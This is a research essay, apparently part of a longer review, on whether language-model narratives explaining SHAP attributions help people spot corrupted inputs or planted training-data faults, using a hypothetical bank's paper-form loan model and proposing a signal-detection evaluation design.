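Accuracy with placebo narratives was 45.8%, close to the accuracy with real narratives and with none. Average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.81 without a narrative, 3.95 with a real one and 3.90 with a placebo. The difference between real and placebo narratives was not significant. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raised confidence, regardless of its content.

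That conclusion goes a little too far. The increase with placebo narratives just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.051), and the averages combine two judges that behaved differently:

| Judge | No narrative | Real narrative | Placebo narrative |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.62 | 3.90 | 3.71 |
| GPT-4o | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.09 |

DeepSeek-R1's confidence rose about three times as much with a real narrative as with a placebo, so the narrative's content seems to have mattered. GPT-4o's confidence did not rise with real narratives and rose slightly with placebos. The increases are small for a five-point scale.

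The test is still a good idea, and its accuracy result raises doubts about the value of narratives. Replacing the correct narrative with a placebo, which normally gives the wrong forecast and the wrong contributions, made no detectable difference to the judges' accuracy. The correct figures were in the same prompt.

### Correct warnings fell from 30% to 15%

For the fifth task, the researchers corrupted the inputs for all 60 test weeks. In the colder part of the year, they replaced the household's recent consumption with figures below the lowest on record. These started at about 51 kWh for the previous week, compared with the model's average forecast of 177 kWh. In the warmer part, they raised recent consumption above the highest figure on record. They then reran the model and SHAP and had the language models write new narratives. They intended the narratives to describe the attributions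 correctly and the attributions to describe the model correctly, while the forecasts bore no relation to what the household had used.

The judges had to decide whether each forecast was reliable. When the inputs were corrupted, they correctly called the forecast unreliable 30% of the time without a narrative and 15% of the time with one. Lukassen and colleagues had thought a language model might use its general knowledge to point out odd inputs, but they report that it explained the misleading attributions as if they made sense.

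The two judges again differed greatly:

| Judge | Corrupted inputs flagged, no narrative | Corrupted inputs flagged, narrative | Normal inputs flagged, no narrative | Normal inputs flagged, narrative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55% | 29% | 10% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 30% | 15% | 5% | 2% |

GPT-4o almost never produced a warning, so nearly all of the effect comes from DeepSeek-R1. The result could therefore easily change with another language model, and newer models may detect corrupted inputs more often.

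The narratives also made DeepSeek-R1 less likely to flag normal inputs. It may have become readier to trust any forecast, rather than worse at telling good inputs from bad ones. Psychologists separate the two with a measure of discrimination:

$$d'=z(\text{corrupted inputs flagged})-z(\text{normal inputs flagged})$$

The function *z* converts each percentage into a position on a bell curve. For DeepSeek-R1, *d*′ is about 1.4 without narratives and 1.3 with them, so its ability to tell the inputs apart barely changed, but it raised warnings less readily. This resembles the experiments in which lay people followed an AI more often whether it was right or wrong. Fewer warnings are no less harmful to someone with corrupted data than a loss of that ability would be, but they suggest a different remedy, because a reader who still has some sense of what looks odd may only need encouragement to report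 it.

The wording of the narratives may have caused some of this trust. The prompt included an instruction to explain how much confidence to place in the forecast, along with the model's average accuracy, which is the same for good and corrupted inputs. In the published example, which has normal inputs, GPT-4o wrote, "You can reasonably trust the prediction", and suggested a margin of 25 kWh, but the forecast was off by 33 kWh. A refusal letter with no statement about the model's reliability might affect its readers less.

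It is also uncertain how well language models can stand in for people. Lukassen and colleagues cite research by Bona and colleagues in which language models matched human ratings of explanations on broad qualities but were weaker at checking numbers. Lukassen and colleagues think people might be misled even more than the models, because fluent text sways people more easily. That is plausible, but a householder who knows that the heating was on all winter might immediately recognise a figure of 51 kWh as wrong.

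A fault in the training data is harder to see than one in the inputs. A careful reader could have spotted the problem in the corrupted weeks from their strange inputs, but a loan applicant can't see that the bank has mislabelled other people's loans. If a narrative can make readers overlook a figure that is visibly wrong, it is unlikely to help them find a fault in records they never see.

### The experiment that seems to be missing

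There appears to be no published experiment in which lay people read narratives written by a language model about a model with a fault planted in its training data, although one may exist. Several studies cover part of the question.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes tests with 1,150 people recruited online, who studied an image classifier's decisions and then tried to predict them. The researchers used pictures of huskies and wolves to bias one classifier. Anyone who can predict a biased classifier's mistakes has in effect found its fault, so prediction is a practical test for people who don't know the technical terms. Uninformative explanations left people worse at predicting the classifier than no explanation did. The placebo narratives about electricity, by contrast, had no detectable effect on accuracy.

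In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people judged a language model's answers that came with different kinds of explanation, and the researchers controlled how often the answers were right. They chose participants who could follow an explanation but couldn't check the answer themselves, much like someone whose application has been refused. However, the faults were wrong answers, not patterns that a model had learned from bad records.

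| Study | Planted fault | Explanation | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adebayo and colleagues, 2020 | Training data, model or inputs | Heat maps | People, mostly with machine-learning experience |
| Adebayo and colleagues, 2022 | Training data | Heat maps, concepts, training pictures | People, about half with little or no such experience |
| Cardozo and colleagues | Training data | Heat maps, concepts, training pictures | A computer program |
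| *Sparks of Explainability* | Training data | Explanations of images | People recruited online |
| Sieker and colleagues | Inputs (pictures without colour) | Text | People |
| Lukassen and colleagues | Inputs | Narratives based on SHAP | Language models |
| *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* | Wrong answers | Text by language models | People unable to check the answers |

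The greyscale experiment by Sieker and colleagues is probably the closest to a test of faulty training data, because people read text about systems with a hidden defect and didn't notice it. But those systems lacked information about the picture they were given, whereas a model trained on bad records can have complete information about the applicant.

How people would react probably depends on whether the planted pattern sounds reasonable. *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025) reports a small study of a model that detects fake reviews partly from odd cue words. When participants saw the words without an explanation, some made up reasons, which were often wrong. When a language model suggested broader patterns behind the words, participants examined the suggestions carefully but tended to accept those that matched their own rules of thumb. On this evidence, a cue as odd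 as "Chicago" at least makes people ask why it matters, but they may well believe a narrative claiming that people who apply on paper are disorganised with money.

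## Changes to the tool that could expose data problems

A bank that wanted applicants to question the paper-form narrative could change its explanation tool in several ways. The changes differ mainly in what information they add, and that largely determines which gap each can narrow.

| Change | What it adds | Gap it can narrow | Evidence from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that check the text | Nothing beyond the attribution | Text against attribution | A survey of 15 readers |
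| Retrieved domain knowledge | What experts would expect | Model against world, if the tool reports mismatches | None yet for the clinical system described below |
| Facts about the training data | Where the records and labels came from | Model against world | Several studies, mostly of trust and understanding |
| Warnings, rival explanations, judging first | A different way of reading | None alone | Mostly from related experiments |

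These changes do little to narrow the gap between the attributions and how the model actually behaves. To do that, a tool has to run the model on altered inputs.

### Agents that check the text

He and Martens built agents that revise a narrative until a program finds no mismatch with the SHAP table in rank, sign or value, or until they reach the limit on rounds. Some versions add a critic that gives the narrator the correct answer.

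He and Martens tested this on 100 narratives about loans, exams, football, diabetes and strokes, choosing the worst of four batches as their starting point. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, two revisions cut the number of narratives with errors from 30 to 3, and every sign was then correct. When five language models voted on what each narrative meant, only one unfaithful narrative remained.

A checking loop also helps with data faults, because it can restore the direction of an unexpected effect when the narrator has reversed it. In one pupil's table, a lack of family support raised the predicted chance of passing, but the narrator described it as a disadvantage. Claude's checking loop removed errors of this kind.

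The results were much worse when He and Martens added an agent to improve the flow of the text. Between 25 and 28 of Claude's 100 narratives still had errors after two revisions, partly because the new agent proposed changes that contradicted the SHAP table. It also handled odd attributions inconsistently. For a 29-year-old whose youth had slightly raised the predicted risk of diabetes, it suggested adding "paradoxically", which is close to a warning. Another draft included a guess that a pupil's perfect attendance had counted against them because it "may signal other unmeasured factors". The agent dropped the "may" and stated as fact that the model associates perfect attendance with such factors.

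Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *Who Are You Explaining To?*, built a system that writes separate narratives for patients, clinicians and data scientists. One language model plans the text, another writes it and a third reviews it, all using a fixed card with the prediction, the SHAP values and descriptions of the features. The reviewer checks five things:

- whether the text keeps to the card
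- whether each effect has the right direction and relative size
- whether the text describes the model's behaviour and avoids claims about causes or diagnoses
- whether it avoids unsafe medical advice
- whether it suits the reader.

In one case, the reviewer rejected an explanation that listed high blood pressure among the reasons for a predicted stroke, even though high blood pressure had lowered the prediction.

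Language models acting as judges ranked the system's patient narratives first among 14 systems, but the patient version followed the attribution least closely of the system's three versions. Its narratives matched the direction of about 70% of the effects, compared with 99% for simpler systems that only described the reader in the prompt. Some of this difference may come from vague wording that was hard to score. The patient version also leaves out the patient's actual figures and places features that patients can change, such as body mass index, higher in the list. Five lay readers rated it 4.2 out of 5 for understandability and 3.0 for trust, but the sample is too small to be conclusive.

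Suppose the bank's narrator writes that applying on paper raised the applicant's predicted risk, and that paper applicants tend to be less organised with their finances. The program by He and Martens would find that the feature, sign and value are correct. It would then return its standard message, "After checking, the narrative is 100% faithful to the SHAP table", and the loop would stop before the first revision.

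Musicco and colleagues' reviewer would probably delete the remark about organisation, because nothing on the card supports it. That would improve the explanation, but the rest of it would still pass. If the narrator had added that most paper applications came from one branch, the reviewer should delete that too, because the card doesn't mention branches. A strict checker can therefore remove a true warning unless a developer has put the relevant facts on the card.

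### Added medical knowledge

A tool can also look up background knowledge and pass it to the language model (retrieval-augmented generation). *NEURON* (Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to explain predictions of which heart-failure patients in intensive care would die in hospital. Besides the SHAP values, the language model receives the patient's notes, related medical concepts and a hand-made list of each feature's usual thresholds and expected effect.

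The researchers also added medical concepts linked to each hospital admission to the prediction models, which raised their best model's score from 0.73 to 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing. If the concepts come from final diagnosis codes, some of that gain could be leakage, and an explanation that draws on medical knowledge would make the leak look like sound clinical reasoning.

Another language model then rated the narratives, and SHAP values written out as plain text, from 0 to 1.

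| Quality | SHAP values as text | Narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Plausibility | 0.707 | 0.852 |
| Usefulness | 0.502 | 0.823 |
| Help in making sense of the case | 0.270 | 0.793 |
| Average | 0.558 | 0.807 |

The narratives were hardly more faithful than the plain text, so nearly all of the improvement was in how sensible and useful they seemed. The scores are averages over 30 runs that apparently concerned a single patient. Chandrasekaran and colleagues plan a study with clinicians.

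A tool could check a model's attributions against a list of the effects doctors expect. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, mention a model in which having asthma lowered the predicted risk of death from pneumonia, presumably because doctors treat patients with asthma more intensively. The tool could tell users that doctors would expect asthma to raise the risk.

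NEURON's evaluation discourages reporting unexpected effects. One of its measures compares each statement in a narrative with the expected effect and gives 1 for agreement, 0.5 for a neutral mention and 0 for a contradiction. A statement that correctly reported that asthma lowered the predicted risk would get 0, while one that wrongly said asthma raised it would get 1.

The language model can also use medical knowledge to make an odd attribution sound reasonable, and as built, the system seems more likely to do this than to expose the problem. NEURON's prompt forbids any mention of SHAP or the model's inner workings. In the published example, the language model wrote that the patient's low oxygen was "likely due to pulmonary edema". Readers can't tell whether the prediction model used this information or the language model added it afterwards as a medical inference.

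The list of expected effects would be more useful for checking the SHAP signs before the tool writes the explanation. Qu and colleagues tested whether a language model can predict which effects people expect. They used BART, a small language model, to estimate whether each of 600 words was more likely to express praise or criticism in Amazon reviews. Five people also judged each word, and the correlation between BART's estimates and their judgements was 0.91. A tool could use such estimates to predict which attributions will puzzle readers, but it would miss the paper form if the model's estimate matched the effect, which most readers would find natural.

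### Facts about the training data

An applicant could question the paper form only if they knew that most paper applications came from one branch. That fact is in neither the SHAP table nor any banking textbook. The survey *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) lists several studies in which facts about the training data helped users understand a model. However, the main experiment by Qu and colleagues shows that understanding a model is easier than finding a fault in it.

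Researchers trained models to separate positive from negative product reviews, then picked out words with a surprising effect. "Problems", for example, predicts a positive review, which makes sense once a reader sees phrases such as "no more problems". Each of 300 participants considered four such words, deciding whether each word pointed to a positive or a negative review and whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence.

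One group got no help. The others saw a pie chart of positive and negative training reviews containing the word, 50 sample reviews, common phrases with the word, or the chart with either the reviews or the phrases. Without help, people got the direction right half the time and both answers right a quarter of the time, no better than guessing. The table shows where each kind of help made a statistically significant improvement.

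| Extra information | Direction right | Both answers right | Valid examples of how people use the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pie chart | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sample reviews | No | Yes | Yes |
| Common phrases | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chart and reviews | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chart and phrases | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The two combinations also increased people's trust in the system, which the chart alone did not.

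However, every word in this part of the study was good evidence, because the researchers deliberately left out odd effects caused by anomalies in the data. The right answer to the second question was therefore always yes. The experiment measured how well the extra information persuaded people to accept sound features, and information that persuaded them to accept every feature, sound or not, would have scored just as well. Qu and colleagues warn that figures alone may lead people to accept a feature without understanding why it works.

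The same chart for the bank would show that paper applicants defaulted much more often than online applicants, which is the misleading pattern the model learned. A comparison with the bank that mislabelled renters shows that a fact about the data helps with some faults but not others.

| Fact shown to the applicant | Bank with two branches | Bank with undelivered letters |
|---|---|---|
| Default rate among similar applicants | Supports the fault | Supports the fault |
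| Number of similar applicants | Falsely reassuring | Falsely reassuring |
| A few similar past cases | Look normal without the branch | Look normal |
| Whether the applicant is outside the training range | No warning | No warning |
| Where the records came from | Can reveal the fault | No help |
| How the bank decided who had defaulted | No help | Reveals the fault |

A program can calculate the first four facts from the training table. The last two usually have to come from someone who knows how the bank keeps its files, so they take the most work to provide.

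In *EUCA* (2021), some participants wanted to see where their own case lay in the training data, and one said they would be more confident in a prediction with "a big pool of data to pull from". It makes sense to want more data when a prediction depends on only five similar applicants, but a pool of 1,000 paper applications doesn't help if 900 come from the wrong branch.

Notes about unusual values may also have less effect than hoped. *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022) reports that pointing them out helped users understand a forecasting model's large errors, but did not change their trust in the model or their support for using it. The paper suggests that the model make no prediction when the values are too unusual. This would protect people who ignore the note, and could have stopped the electricity forecasts that Lukassen and colleagues made from corrupted inputs.

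In *Data-Centric Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2021) came closer to providing the last two facts. Their page of questions and answers explained how developers had collected the training data, whom the data covered, what the data were suitable for and what problems they might have. All 17 people in the first study liked the idea. Nine hadn't known that machine-learning systems could be unfair, and one reasoned, "Since it is a computer [program], it should be fair." In a second study, with 27 people and four imagined systems, the page prompted participants to think about how a system was trained and affected how much they trusted it. Non-experts found the page clear, although some experts had doubted that they would.

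Anik and Bunt's later study, *Supporting User Critiques of AI Systems via Training Dataset Explanations* (2024), examined what 39 people wrote when they criticised a system. According to the project summary *Does Explanation Presentation Format Affect How Users Assess and Understand AI?*, participants saw the same facts as either a narrative or questions and answers. This affected how accurate their criticisms were, so a bank would need to choose the format as carefully as the facts.

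### Warnings, rival explanations and judging first

*Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (Anik and Bunt, 2026) proposes warning labels and statements of what an explanation is not meant to do. In a refusal letter, such a statement might read, "These reasons describe how our model works and are not advice on becoming a safer borrower."

The safest design would put a warning first, outside the narrative. A program could insert it word for word, so the language model could not soften it or drop it to meet a word limit. NEURON already uses ordinary code to write the sections that list the predictive model's main features, to reduce the risk of made-up details.

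General warnings probably do little by themselves, as the dog-breed experiment by Adebayo and colleagues suggests. A useful warning would therefore name the suspected weakness.

A tool could also offer rival explanations, for example that people who apply on paper manage money less carefully, or that the branch with most of the paper forms had more defaults for some other reason. These give the applicant a question to ask, though they add no evidence. A heat map to compare with the text helped the doctors who read chest X-rays, but a list of alternative diagnoses did not help the radiologists, so a rival explanation at the bottom of a list may have little effect.

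The tool could also require readers to commit to a judgement before they see the explanation. The skin study gives some support for this, because physicians who saw the AI's answer before forming their own view became more dependent on it. The method suits employees who handle appeals, who could assess the applicant's finances before opening the model's explanation. A refused applicant has no decision to make, but the tool could still ask them, before they read the explanation, whether they would expect the form they used to affect their chance of repaying.

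### The paper-form letter, rewritten

The original letter might read:

> We estimate a 23% risk that you would not repay this loan, which is above our limit of 20%. The main reason is that you applied on paper. Paper applicants tend to be less organised with their finances.

A version that discloses the weakness could be:

> This decision may be wrong. Nine in ten of the paper applications in our records came from one branch, where far more borrowers defaulted than at our other branch. We have not checked whether paper applicants repay less often than online applicants at the same branch. You can ask us to do so and to have a member of staff review your finances. Our model estimates a 23% risk that you would not repay this loan, which is above our limit of 20%. The only fact it used about you is that you applied on paper. Its estimate for online applicants is 7%. Applying again online would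 change the estimate but would not make you more likely to repay.

A tool could write most of the second paragraph using the attribution and one extra run of the model with "paper" changed to "online".

The first paragraph is harder. The branch isn't in the training table, so someone has to suspect that it matters, find it in another file and match it to the loans. A program can then calculate the "nine in ten" figure. If the bank had never recorded the branch, it could honestly write only that it doesn't know where the paper applications came from.

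Once the bank has checked, it should correct the model and reconsider past refusals. Sending warnings about a known fault would leave applicants to deal with the bank's mistake. The rewritten letter is only for use while the bank suspects a weakness but hasn't yet confirmed it or ruled it out.

### Length, false alarms and trust

The new letter is about three times as long as the old one, although the model uses only one feature. With several features, the warnings could easily become longer than the reasons. Readers may mind the length less than designers expect. Anik and Bunt (2026) found in *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations* that people preferred detailed accounts of the training data even though these took more mental effort. Revealing the details in stages did not reduce that effort.

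False alarms are a bigger problem, because most decisions may involve no serious fault. Suppose a checker flagged 55% of faulty cases and 10% of sound ones, as DeepSeek-R1 did with the electricity inputs when it had no narratives. If a data fault affected one application in 20, 1,000 letters would contain about 28 correct warnings and 95 false ones. Applicants would soon learn to skip the warnings. The bank's staff could investigate all 123 before sending the letters, and would probably find that many had the same cause.

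The effect on trust is hard to predict. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), adding an explanation lowered people's reported trust in a classifier that was right 97% of the time, but made no difference to their trust in one that was almost always wrong. One expert in Anik and Bunt's 2021 interviews feared that a list of problems would bring complaints whether or not the system was fair. But in *EXMOS* (2024), healthcare experts reported more trust in the predictions when they learned about problems in the data. Disclosing a serious weakness could therefore make a bank's customers trust its model more.

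Asking people how much they trust a model can also mislead. In the 2019 study, people reported similar trust in the accurate classifier whether its explanations were faithful or random, yet they followed its advice more often when the explanations were faithful. To measure a warning's effect, the bank would therefore have to count how many applicants challenge sound refusals and how many challenge faulty ones.

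## An evaluation that would catch hidden data artefacts

A bank can count how many applicants challenge faulty refusals only if someone knows which refusals are faulty. Most published scores for explanations don't require this knowledge because they measure the quality of the text or the attribution instead. The bank's original letter, which gave the paper form as the reason for refusal and added that paper applicants tend to be less organised with their finances, could score very well on these measures.

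### Scores that the paper-form letter would pass

Explanations can score close to perfect on automatic checks. *FairFRESH* (2026), which describes a system that recommends food to households, reports results between 98.7% and 100% on four such checks of 1,000 explanations. In the heart-failure system by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, the narratives covered features that made up 94.2% of the total size of the SHAP values. The bank's model uses only one feature, the paper form, so a letter that names it covers 100%.

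Language models that grade explanations can cover a wider range of qualities. *XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) used one to rate explanations from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including clarity, faithfulness and whether the explanation helps people trust the predictive model to the right degree. The language model rated them in the role of an end user, a manager or a technical specialist. Its ratings correlated fairly strongly with people's (0.69), though the researchers don't offer it as a substitute for people. But none of the eight qualities concerns the records behind the predictive model, so people and the language model could agree completely that the paper-form letter is clear and helpful without anyone checking those records.

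Asking readers whether they are satisfied doesn't work either. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), people solved chess puzzles with an AI assistant that gave some of them useful explanations and others placebos, which sounded like explanations but gave no real help. The group with useful explanations scored significantly higher on the puzzles, but the two groups were about equally satisfied.

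### The 2026 audit of Shapley measures

In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested whether the usual mathematical measures of an attribution predict how much it helps people. They compared eight versions of SHAP, including interventional and conditional SHAP, which differ in how they fill in the features the calculation treats as unknown. The 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases involving credit, income, maternal health and card fraud. For each case, they saw the model's risk score, usually with a chart of the four largest SHAP values and short automatic sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". They decided whether the case was a risk, and rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation.

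None of the eight versions significantly improved people's accuracy compared with no explanation. Three of them, including conditional SHAP, raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by about half. Accuracy depended far more on the model's score, and participants were wrong more often the further that score was from the recorded outcome. They may have been following the score, or the same cases may have been hard for both the participants and the model.

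The mathematical measures predicted people's reactions poorly. One common test removes features in order of importance and records how quickly the model's predictions become uncertain. The version of SHAP that sets unknown features to zero did best on this test but had the lowest clarity ratings. The version that concentrated most on a few features also had low clarity ratings, although designers often assume that shorter lists are easier to read.

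This is good evidence that the measures can't predict how clear a chart will seem. It is weaker evidence about usefulness, because even a measure that predicted confidence would have been a bad guide when confidence rose without accuracy. Most participants knew something about machine learning, so the results may not hold for lay readers. The audit wasn't designed to study data faults, though it included one by accident. Its German Credit records came from the 1994 release with the wrong code table, and none of the questions gave participants a reason to mention the fault.

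In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue that, when there is no known correct attribution to compare with, a score for explanations of single predictions should be able to change when either the applicant or the model changes. It also shouldn't depend on how the model treats people who could not exist. Many scores fail these conditions. A score that compares only the order and signs of two features gives an explanation the same mark whether the model's weights are 0.99 and 0.01 or 0.02 and 0.01.

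Their alternative, AXE, measures how well the top features in an attribution predict the model's output across real records. This is a sensible check of an attribution against its model, but the paper form would get a perfect score because it predicts every output of the bank's model. A planted fault helps because researchers only need to know what is wrong with the records, not the ideal attribution.

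### Training a clean model and a contaminated one

The following test is a proposal that combines existing steps, most of them from research on images, sound or charts. Nobody appears to have run the whole test on written narratives.

Researchers would make two copies of a set of real loan records and add a column to each showing whether the application was on a paper form. In the clean copy, they would assign paper forms at random. In the contaminated copy, they would assign nine in ten of the paper forms to the branch with more defaults. Both copies would have the same number of paper forms, and neither would have a column for the branch. Both would keep genuine features such as the account balance, so that each model has legitimate information to use.

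The next step is to confirm that only the contaminated model relies on the form. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) trained sound classifiers on pairs of data sets, such as applause with laughter in the background and applause without it. They tested the contaminated classifiers on recordings without the background sound. For flowing liquid recorded with women's voices, the score fell from 0.85 to 0.58. For dogs recorded with clocks, it stayed at about 0.79, so that classifier had not learned to rely on the clock. Without this test, the researchers would have blamed the explanation for omitting clocks.

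For the bank, the equivalent is a test set in which each branch has equal numbers of paper and online applicants. On this set, the simple model that uses only the form has an average squared error of 0.134, up from 0.121 on the original records and worse than the 0.128 from predicting 15% for everyone. The spurious score that Adebayo and colleagues used gives a second confirmation.

The letters shown to readers should be about applicants whom both models refuse, with similar predicted risks. Otherwise readers might react to a surprising risk figure rather than the explanation. Researchers should also train several pairs of models, in case one pair has an unusual weakness.

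Bolaños and colleagues' study is also the closest precedent for using verbal descriptions to expose a planted fault. Their system picks out the parts of each recording that influenced the classifier, has several language models describe them, and summarises what 30 recordings have in common. The summaries named three of the four backgrounds that the classifiers had learned to rely on, but described the fourth, wind, only as "continuous sound". None of the planted backgrounds appeared in the summaries for the clean classifiers.

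This is encouraging, but a refusal letter covers one applicant, not 30. The study also didn't ask outside listeners to judge the summaries. The summary for the clean applause classifier included "beep" and "explosion", and someone who didn't know the classifier was clean might well have reported them as faults.

### Checking the text and running the controls

Before anyone reads the narratives, a program should compare them with their attributions, as He and Martens do in their checking loop. A reader can't object to the paper form if the language model left it out or reversed its effect. Researchers should analyse narratives with these errors separately and report how many there were, because deleting them would make the tool look better than it is.

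Three controls then show what readers and language models are responding to. The first is a placebo narrative. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reviews earlier experiments with placebo explanations, including one in which people were much more likely to agree with an AI classifier when they were given a placebo than when they were given no explanation. Here, the placebo should come from the clean model and describe another applicant with the same decision and very similar details, so that readers don't notice the switch. Swapping narratives at random, as Lukassen and colleagues did, wouldn't be enough, because any letter from the contaminated model might mention the paper form and so reveal the fault.

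In the second control, researchers alter the attribution table given to the language model. For example, they could replace "applied on paper" with "applied on a Tuesday" but keep the +8 points. If the model explains why Tuesday applicants are risky, its reasons deserve very little trust. If readers object to Tuesdays but accept the paper form, they are judging whether a pattern sounds odd. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues used altered tables to test language models, but using them to test lay readers is a proposal.

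The third control is a model trained on shuffled labels. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) shuffled the labels of a set of pictures and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network can only guess the labels of new pictures, so its heat maps should look quite different from those of a properly trained network. But some methods still traced the outline of the object, and the researchers thought that an analyst could mistake these maps for legitimate explanations.

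For the loan model, researchers would shuffle the outcomes among the bank's 2,000 past borrowers and train a new model on the result. The data would still contain 300 defaults, but they would be assigned to borrowers at random. The researchers would then use the tool to explain the new model's predictions for the same applicants. Some features will rank highest even if all the SHAP values are small, and the language model would still be prompted to write a story about them. These narratives should sound less confident than the ones about the real model.

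To test this, researchers could remove the numbers from both sets of narratives, mix the narratives together and ask people how certain each one sounds. Equal ratings would mean that a narrative's tone doesn't indicate whether the model has learned anything. This control has been used on image explanations, but applying it to narratives is a proposal.

A difference between the two sets of narratives isn't enough. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) points out that an explanation can do well on a related test, which randomises the model, just because it contains random noise. Language models also vary their wording, so researchers need to know how much narratives from the same table differ. A milder version of the control uses fewer wrong labels. *How Good is your Explanation?* (2020) trained image models with 5%, 10% and 30% wrong labels and found that explanations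 became less consistent as the share rose. Researchers could test whether narratives also become gradually less assured.

Shuffling the labels only within each branch would show that the paper form's points come from the branches. Branch A would keep its 5% default rate and branch B its 25%, so the form would still get about +8 points, even though the shuffle removes any effect it has within a branch. Shuffling all the labels can't show this, because it destroys the link between the form and default altogether. The bank can shuffle within branches only if it recorded the branch.

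### What the readers see

The readers should be lay people who know nothing about the planted fault. Each should see letters from only one model. The proposed groups are as follows.

| Explanation | What the group shows |
|---|---|
| None | How often people suspect a fault anyway |
| SHAP chart | Whether the numbers alone reveal it |
| Narrative | What the prose adds or hides |
| Narrative with data facts | Whether information about the records helps |
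| Placebo narrative | The effect of having any text |

Both models refuse the same applicants, so readers of the first and last formats see the same material whichever model is supposed to have made the decision, and each of these formats needs only one group of readers. The other three formats need two groups each, one for each model, which makes eight groups in all.

The letters for both models have to include the data facts. If the contaminated model's letter states that nine in ten paper applications came from one branch, the clean model's letter should state that about half did. Otherwise readers could identify the faulty model just because its letter has a note.

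Some evidence suggests that data facts work well alongside an attribution. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) describes the EXMOS experiment, in which 70 healthcare professionals edited a model's training data and retrained it. Those who saw both SHAP-based explanations and information about data quality improved the model significantly more than those who saw only one. However, the participants were experts who could change the data, which a refused applicant can't do.

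The clean model should also use at least one pattern that is surprising but real, such as the word "problems" appearing in positive product reviews. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people check AI-assisted work, recommends placing true but surprising statements beside the errors. A reader who rejects everything unusual will then raise false alarms.

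After reading, people say whether they think something is wrong with how the model judges applicants and, if so, what. The second answer separates readers who noticed the form from those who only disliked the refusal. They could also say whether applying online would change the bank's estimate and whether it would make the applicant more likely to repay. The checklist in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) includes further precautions, such as running a pilot, registering the plan in advance and avoiding accidental hints.

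### Counting detections and false alarms together

A detection is a reader reporting a fault in the contaminated model, and a false alarm is a reader reporting one in the clean model. The measure of discrimination already applied to the electricity forecasts, *d*′, shows how well readers tell the two models apart. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) pairs it with a second measure, the criterion:

$$c=-\tfrac12\bigl[z(H)+z(F)\bigr]$$

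where *H* is the detection rate, *F* is the false-alarm rate and *z* is the same conversion as in *d*′. The criterion is how much evidence readers need before they report a fault, so a high value means that they are reluctant to do so.

Suppose that a bank compares its narrative with a version that tells readers to be careful, and gets these results:

| Letter | Detections | False alarms | *d*′ | *c* |
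|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative | 30% | 20% | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Narrative with a general warning | 45% | 35% | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The warning raised detections by half, but false alarms rose by the same 15 points. Readers had become more willing to report a fault, but no better at telling a faulty model from a sound one. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* states that "a test that scores only hits rewards suspicion", and if the bank counted only detections, this warning would look like a success.

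*Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) already proposes this approach for explanations of recommendations. The evaluation should still report the hit and false-alarm rates beside *d*′, because a bank may reasonably accept more false alarms if a missed fault would harm many people.

Neither measure works when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because *z* is then infinite. The usual correction adds half to the number of reports and one to the number of cases. In the electricity experiment, GPT-4o without a narrative flagged three of 60 forecasts with corrupted inputs and none of 60 normal ones. The corrected rates are 3.5/61 and 0.5/61, which give a *d*′ of about 0.8. That is higher than the *d*′ for either letter in the table, but it is based on only three warnings.

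### How many readers and narratives

Suppose that a narrative cut people's detections from 30% to 15%, as it did for the language models in the electricity experiment. To have an 80% chance of finding that difference between two groups, with the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

$$n=\frac{\Bigl(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\Bigr)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

readers. Here *p*₁ is 0.30, *p*₂ is 0.15 and *p* with a bar is their average, 0.225. The answer is 121 readers per group, or 968 for all eight groups. With 40 per group, the number that Marusich and colleagues recruited, the chance of finding the difference would be only about 36%.

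Marusich and colleagues partly made up for their smaller groups by having each person make 20 decisions. That would help much less here, because all the letters from the contaminated model share one fault, and a reader who notices it once will probably report it every time. Each reader should therefore give one verdict on the model, however many letters they read.

Even 121 readers per group would be too few for some comparisons. Showing that a detection rate of 30% is really higher than a false-alarm rate of 20% takes about 294 readers for each model. Telling a *d*′ of 0.32 from one of 0.26 would take more than 16,000 per group. The bank in the example could conclude only that it had no evidence that the warning made readers more discerning.

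A similar calculation applies to the language model's own warnings. Suppose researchers generate 60 narratives about the contaminated model and none contains a warning. If the true warning rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no warnings would be (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 4.9%, so the result is compatible with a warning in up to about one narrative in 20. Bringing that limit below 1% takes 299 narratives without a warning. The calculation also assumes that the narratives are independent, and 60 narratives from one prompt about one fault are closer to the same test repeated. Testing several faults, models and prompts would give a more reliable answer.

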